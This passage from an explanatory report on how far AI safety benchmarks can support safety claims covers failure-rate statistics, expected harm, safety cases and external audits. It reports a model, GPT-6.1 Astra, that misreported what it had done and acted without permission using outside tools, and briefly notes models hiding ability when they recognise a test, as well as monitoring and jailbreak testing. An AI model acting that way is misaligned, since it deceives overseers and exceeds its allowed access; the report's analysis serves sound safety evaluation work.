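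The rate also needs a stated denominator. If only 1% of conversations about symptoms involve an emergency, then one dangerous reply per 1,000 conversations means that the chatbot mishandles one emergency in ten. A manager who would accept the rate per conversation might reject the rate per emergency.

Somebody also has to decide which rate is acceptable. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that even a perfect measurement can lead to a wrong conclusion if the pass mark doesn't fit the consequences of a mistake. Yu and colleagues describe engineering standards in other industries that explicitly define acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure.

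### From the score to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish between a criterion, which testers can observe directly, and a construct, which they can't. The share of replies that contain dangerous advice is a criterion, while trustworthiness is a construct. The evidence a claim needs depends on which of the two it concerns, and on how far it goes beyond what the testers measured.

Suppose the chatbot gives no dangerous advice in 1,000 test conversations. The table shows the evidence each possible conclusion would require, in addition to the evidence in the rows above it.

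| Conclusion | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It gave no dangerous advice in the test | The judges can recognise dangerous advice |
| It rarely gives the clinic's patients dangerous advice | The test conversations cover what patients ask and resemble the way they ask it |
| Few patients with an emergency wait because of it | The advice in the test predicts what patients do |
| It is trustworthy | An agreed definition of trustworthiness, and agreement with other measures of it |

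The second row requires content validity and external validity, meaning that the result carries over to other settings. Salaudeen and colleagues consider both necessary for every claim. The third row requires evidence that the test predicts a separate outcome. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots shows how badly such a prediction can fail.

Claims about abstract qualities are the hardest to support. Psychologists support them with an account of how those qualities relate to one another and to things that people can observe. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that nobody has developed such an account for AI. A developer can therefore support a narrow claim about dangerous advice much more easily than a broad one about trustworthiness.

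Salaudeen and colleagues also ask what happens when people act on the scores. If clinics choose chatbots by their rate of dangerous advice, a developer can improve its score by making its chatbot tell everyone with a headache to go to hospital, which would leave patients and hospitals worse off. The clinic's claim about dangerous advice therefore needs to be paired with one about unnecessary alarms.

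### "It cannot" and "it will not"

A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a particular harm, or that it is able to but won't in practice. These arguments need different evidence.

If a model can't find flaws in well-protected software, it can't do so for any user, however they phrase the request. To support a claim that a model lacks this ability, testers need to try as hard as a determined attacker would, with good tools, plenty of time and perhaps extra training for the model, because failure after a weak attempt is little evidence of inability. They don't need a random sample of ordinary use. Ability benchmarks are useful because a model that fails easy problems in a field, even with help, will probably fail the hard ones too. But a single success disproves the claim, and a model that recognises a test might not show its full ability.

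Claims that a model can't do something also become harder to make as models improve. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. The company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. This was a sensible response to an inconclusive result, because the tests had not shown that the model was dangerous, but OpenAI could no longer argue that it was incapable of being dangerous.

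After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that the model had reached the company's critical threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could, without human direction, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them.

From then on, any claim that Astra was safe had to rest on safeguards. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists stricter isolation, monitoring of all the model's activity during internal use, and a test of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it) that can block internal use. OpenAI also reports that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison doesn't show how often a determined attacker succeeds. Supporting a claim that a model will not do something requires measuring how often the model does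 it, and that rate depends on who is asking and what they try.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose testers draw 1,000 relevant conversations at random, each independent of the others, and find no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

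If the model's failure rate were above 0.3%, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so they can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But a model with a perfect score on the test could still give nearly 3,000 dangerous replies in a million relevant requests.

For large tests, the bound is close to $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials. The table shows how many trials it takes to support a given claim.

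| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

A well-funded test could support the clinic's claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, but usually not a claim of one in a million. Checking three million replies at one minute each would take a person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. For agents that work on a task for hours, even running the trials would be impractical.

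A language model could do the marking, but its mistakes would then matter a great deal. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, people would have to sort through 3,000 false alarms. Missed failures are worse because nobody sees them. If the judge catches a share $s$ of the real failures, a result of zero gives a bound of about

$$p \le \frac{3}{n s}.$$

A judge that misses half of the failures therefore doubles the bound, from 0.3% to 0.6% in a test of 1,000 conversations. To use this formula, the testers need to measure $s$ by giving the judge real failures that people have already identified.

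A test also provides weaker evidence of safety after developers have used it to fix a model's failures. If a model fails one conversation in 1,000, and the developer corrects that fault and repeats the same test, finding zero failures means less than it would have the first time. The developer needs to test the corrected model on 1,000 new conversations.

### When the bound no longer applies

The calculation is valid only if the prompts are a random sample of real use, but the makers of safety benchmarks usually write or select them. A collection of hostile prompts may produce far more failures than ordinary use would. It may also leave out a trick that attackers discover later. The benchmark's failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in real use, and adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't show which.

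Testers also learn less from prompts that resemble one another. Suppose the 1,000 conversations come from 50 templates, and the model handles every version of a template the same way. The testers then have only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

The failure rate can also change while the model stays the same. If the chatbot mishandles 10% of emergencies and nothing else, its overall failure rate is 0.1% when emergencies make up 1% of conversations. If the clinic then closes its telephone line and the share of emergencies rises to 5%, the failure rate rises to 0.5%, which is above the bound from the test.

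An attacker, unlike an ordinary patient, can keep trying. With a failure rate of 0.3% per attempt, and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.997^{100} \approx 26\%.$$

The same model could look very safe after one attempt and unsafe after a thousand, so a claim about safety against attackers should include the number of attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, calls for tests that fix this number in advance.

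Finally, the system and the tests both change. OpenAI (2026) logs changes to its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. On 22 September, it corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had set up the test incorrectly. It also reported that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions. Such corrections are a good sign, but anyone who had based a safety claim on the old figures would have needed to recheck it.

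### From a failure rate to expected harm

A failure rate doesn't show how much harm to expect. For that, one also needs to know how often the dangerous situation comes up and how bad each failure is:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{exposure} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{severity}.$$

Yu and colleagues illustrate exposure with AIR 2024, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. For each category, they multiplied the share of requests that a model did not refuse by how common such requests were in WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to chatbots. GPT-4o refused about half of the requests for sexual content and about half of those involving violence or extremism, so the two problems looked equally large on the benchmark alone.

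| | Share refused | Share of real requests | Expected answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 50.0% | 5.93% | about 29,700 |
| Violence or extremism | 48.9% | 0.79% | about 4,000 |

The more than sevenfold difference comes almost entirely from exposure. One answer that helps an extremist could do more harm than thousands of explicit stories, so the difference doesn't show that sexual content is the bigger danger. WildChat's users may also differ from other people. Yu and colleagues write that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in risk, but their calculation shows such differences only between categories. It multiplies every model's failure rate in a category by the same number, so it can't change how the models compare within that category.

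Zero failures need an upper bound, as one entry in their results shows. Claude 3 Sonnet refused all the self-harm requests, so its expected number of harmful answers comes out as zero. The refusal rates in that category are all multiples of one ninetieth, which implies that the benchmark had 90 such requests. Zero failures in 90 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.3%. Since self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real use, the upper bound is about 16 harmful answers per million requests, assuming the 90 requests were a random sample.

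Yu and colleagues also work through a case that includes severity. They estimate how much a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users might expect to pay each year for copyright violations. They round each number to a power of ten and get about $10,000. Here are the steps with less rounding.

| Step | Figure | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 per user per day | 3.65 million |
| Requests that try to jailbreak the model | 1% | 36,500 |
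| Attempts that succeed in a copyright violation | 0.6%, from a test of GPT-4 Turbo | 219 |
| Violations that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% | 0.44 |
| Cost | $31,591 per case, a typical award | about $14,000 |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that the result is a rough illustration. Some of the steps look doubtful. The result implies that a service with only 1,000 daily users would face a copyright lawsuit about every two years, which is probably far too often. The 0.2% figure compares lawsuits with takedown notices, which rights holders send after they have noticed a violation, but most chatbot conversations are private. The calculation also treats every jailbreak as an attempt to obtain protected text.

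The cost per case, however, is too low for an estimate of expected harm. The $31,591 figure is the middle of the distribution on a logarithmic scale, which is well below the average because a few awards are enormous. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the average is about $400,000, which would raise the expected cost from $14,000 to almost $180,000 a year. Rare, very expensive failures can make up most of the expected harm, and a small test is less likely to find them than any other kind.

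Even so, the calculation is useful because it shows where the uncertainty is. A better jailbreak benchmark would improve only the 0.6% estimate, while better information about lawsuits could change the answer much more.

### Repairing the benchmarks

Researchers disagree about how much a safety claim should rely on benchmarks. One approach is to improve the benchmarks with methods from measurement theory, such as the four-level framework of Wallach and colleagues. Its advantage is that once researchers have defined a harm, validated the judge and sampled the prompts properly, anyone can reuse the test on the next model with little extra work.

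AIR 2024 is a carefully constructed benchmark. According to Yu and colleagues, it draws on eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and the most complete of three earlier benchmarks covered only 71% of its detailed risk categories. Its automated judge also agreed well with people (0.86, where 1 is complete agreement). But it tests single exchanges and reports refusal rates without a margin of error, so its scores are still far from enough to support a claim about safety in use.

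*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines how testers compare the success rates of attacks on different models. It argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. For example, if someone develops 500 jailbreaks by trial and error against one model and then uses the same set to test a second model, the comparison is unfair. The second model will probably look safer because nobody searched for its weaknesses.

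The main objection to relying on better benchmarks is that some of the missing information isn't in the model's answers. The clinic can't learn from better questions how many patients will have emergencies or whether they will follow the advice. Salaudeen and colleagues also doubt that anyone could build a separate benchmark for every claim people want to make.

### Treating benchmarks as one input

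Risk assessors can make good use of an imperfect benchmark by combining its results with other evidence, such as accident records, user reports and experts' attempts to break the system. The benchmark provides an estimate of the failure rate, and the other sources provide the exposure and severity. The assessor can then see which of these three factors matters most.

Yu and colleagues suggest borrowing the safety margins that engineers use. If a test gives a failure rate of 0.1%, an assessor might plan for 1% to allow for gaps in the test and changes in use. They describe the benchmark rate as a lower bound on the risk in use, which is reasonable if the test is easier than real use. But a benchmark full of jailbreaks could easily overstate how often ordinary users get a harmful reply, so an assessor has to know how the makers chose the prompts before raising or lowering the figure.

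Yu and colleagues cite the objection that AI failures arise from complicated interactions between people, organisations and software, so multiplying a few probabilities gives false reassurance. They reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same problem, and that engineers in those fields use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude, not as exact predictions. This reply is persuasive for common harms, where experience can correct a bad estimate, but much weaker for a harm that has never happened, because nobody has data on its frequency and its severity could be enormous.

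### Safety cases, audits and monitoring

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In its safety case, the clinic might argue that the chatbot recognises most emergencies, that a filter catches most dangerous replies, and that a nurse reviews the remaining doubtful conversations within an hour. A benchmark would support one or two of these steps, not the whole conclusion.

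This approach can support much lower failure rates than testing the model alone. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.3% of conversations and the filter misses 5% of those replies, dangerous advice gets through in 0.015% of conversations, or 150 in a million. But the calculation works only if the filter catches the chatbot's mistakes as reliably as it did in its own tests. If an unusual description of chest pain causes errors in both programs, the filter might miss 60% of the dangerous replies, and 1,800 in a million conversations would be affected. Testers therefore have to evaluate the safeguards together.

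Monitoring a model in use adds evidence that no benchmark can supply. A service with 100,000 relevant conversations a day has three million in a month, and these are real conversations rather than a sample that may not be realistic. The drawback is that the failures harm patients. This may be acceptable for mildly bad advice, but the first time a model helps someone with a biological weapon could be a disaster.

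A company that writes its own safety case also has an obvious interest in the conclusion. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed that outside auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models internally, since a model can cause harm before its release.

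Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. They recommend the lowest level as a starting point for all developers of advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

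They also want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. An accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. This requirement addresses the problem of changing use. For example, if the clinic's claim assumes that emergencies make up 1% of conversations, a monitor can track that share and withdraw the claim when it reaches 2%.

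Even with full access to a model, an auditor would need about three million trials to show by testing alone that its failure rate is below one in a million. Access helps more with questions that documents can answer, such as whether the company left out a bad result. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from it. That is a reason to examine their recommendations carefully, but not to reject them.

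Yu and colleagues cite another objection, that safety cases can't replace risk assessment because they aren't designed to estimate how likely or severe a harm is. A well-written argument could hide the lack of a number. The clinic can avoid this by including the estimates in the safety case, with a rate and a margin of error for each step. For common and moderate harms, a risk assessment with decent data may be enough without the rest of the safety case. Rare disasters would take so many trials to test for that it's hard to see how any benchmark could support the claim by itself.

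### The model that OpenAI did not release

Tests can influence a release even when they can't prove that a model is safe. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

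Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Jain explained that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company as well as after a release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

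Tests can support this kind of decision well. OpenAI had an older model for comparison, and the new one did worse on behaviour that matters in almost any use. The company didn't need to know the exact rate of deception among ChatGPT's users to decide that an increase was unacceptable. If the new model had done better than the older one, the same tests would have been much weaker evidence that the new model was safe.

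The decision is also good evidence that OpenAI's tests are more than publicity, because cancelling a launch is expensive. But neither report gives a failure rate, the number of trials or the pass mark, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the model failed narrowly or badly, or whether a model that just passes would be much safer.

### Who should write and hold the tests?

OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and decided how to respond to the result. In this case it decided against its own commercial interest, but a system that relies on every company doing so every time is fragile. Some of these tasks could instead go to an industry body, a government or independent auditors.

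In a policy statement, OpenAI favours standards that AI companies develop together, starting voluntarily, without waiting for government support. It also wants compatible international methods for measuring what models can do and for deciding when development should slow down or stop. The companies see new failures first and can revise a test quickly. But they also have an incentive to agree on tests that all of them can pass, and a company that fails a test can leave a voluntary scheme.

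A shared safety benchmark, such as AILuminate from the industry consortium MLCommons, makes it harder for each company to pick the test that suits it. But broad categories can hide important differences. In work on AILuminate that Yu and colleagues cite, prompts under a single label such as "violent wrongdoing" fell into groups as different as planning an attack and playing a character in a story. A single failure rate for the whole category would combine these different problems.

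Governments have a stronger claim to decide which harms count and what rate of harm is acceptable, because those are political choices. They can also require companies to give testers access, or place their own evaluators inside the companies. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments should do all the work, since they may lack experts and move too slowly.

Official guidance can't make up for weak measurements either. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviews 52 studies that recommend ways to evaluate AI. It cites recent advice from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, that evaluators should understand and acknowledge the basic limits of measurement. The review leaves out tests of agents because researchers have only recently begun to work out good methods for them.

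Some rules already affect what companies publish. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a document explaining how its safety practices align with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, and with a California law on transparency in frontier AI. Outsiders can hold the company to the commitments in such a document, but it is still the company's own account, and someone with access to the company would have to check whether its practices match.

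Safety testing still lacks a shared protocol. Ulurmak and Kurban compared the public evidence on ten leading models and found no method for testing several aspects of safety that developers had applied consistently to all ten. The developers used different judges, made different assumptions about attackers and allowed different numbers of attempts. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that certifying models requires standardised independent evaluation, which their own comparison of published documents could not replace.

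Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose the measures instead of only checking the ones a company prefers. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and that a separate body have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Companies would get a chance to correct factual errors before publication, but not to influence the conclusions.

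For the clinic's chatbot, this suggests having doctors and patients define dangerous advice and a health regulator set the acceptable rate. An outside tester would draw new conversations from real use, keep them from the developer until the test is over, and run them on the exact version that patients will use. The developer would provide access and explain how the system works. A second group of doctors would check the marking, because errors are harder to find when the questions are hidden. The tester would publish the result whether or not the chatbot passed, along with the share of emergencies among conversations at which the safety claim would no longer hold.
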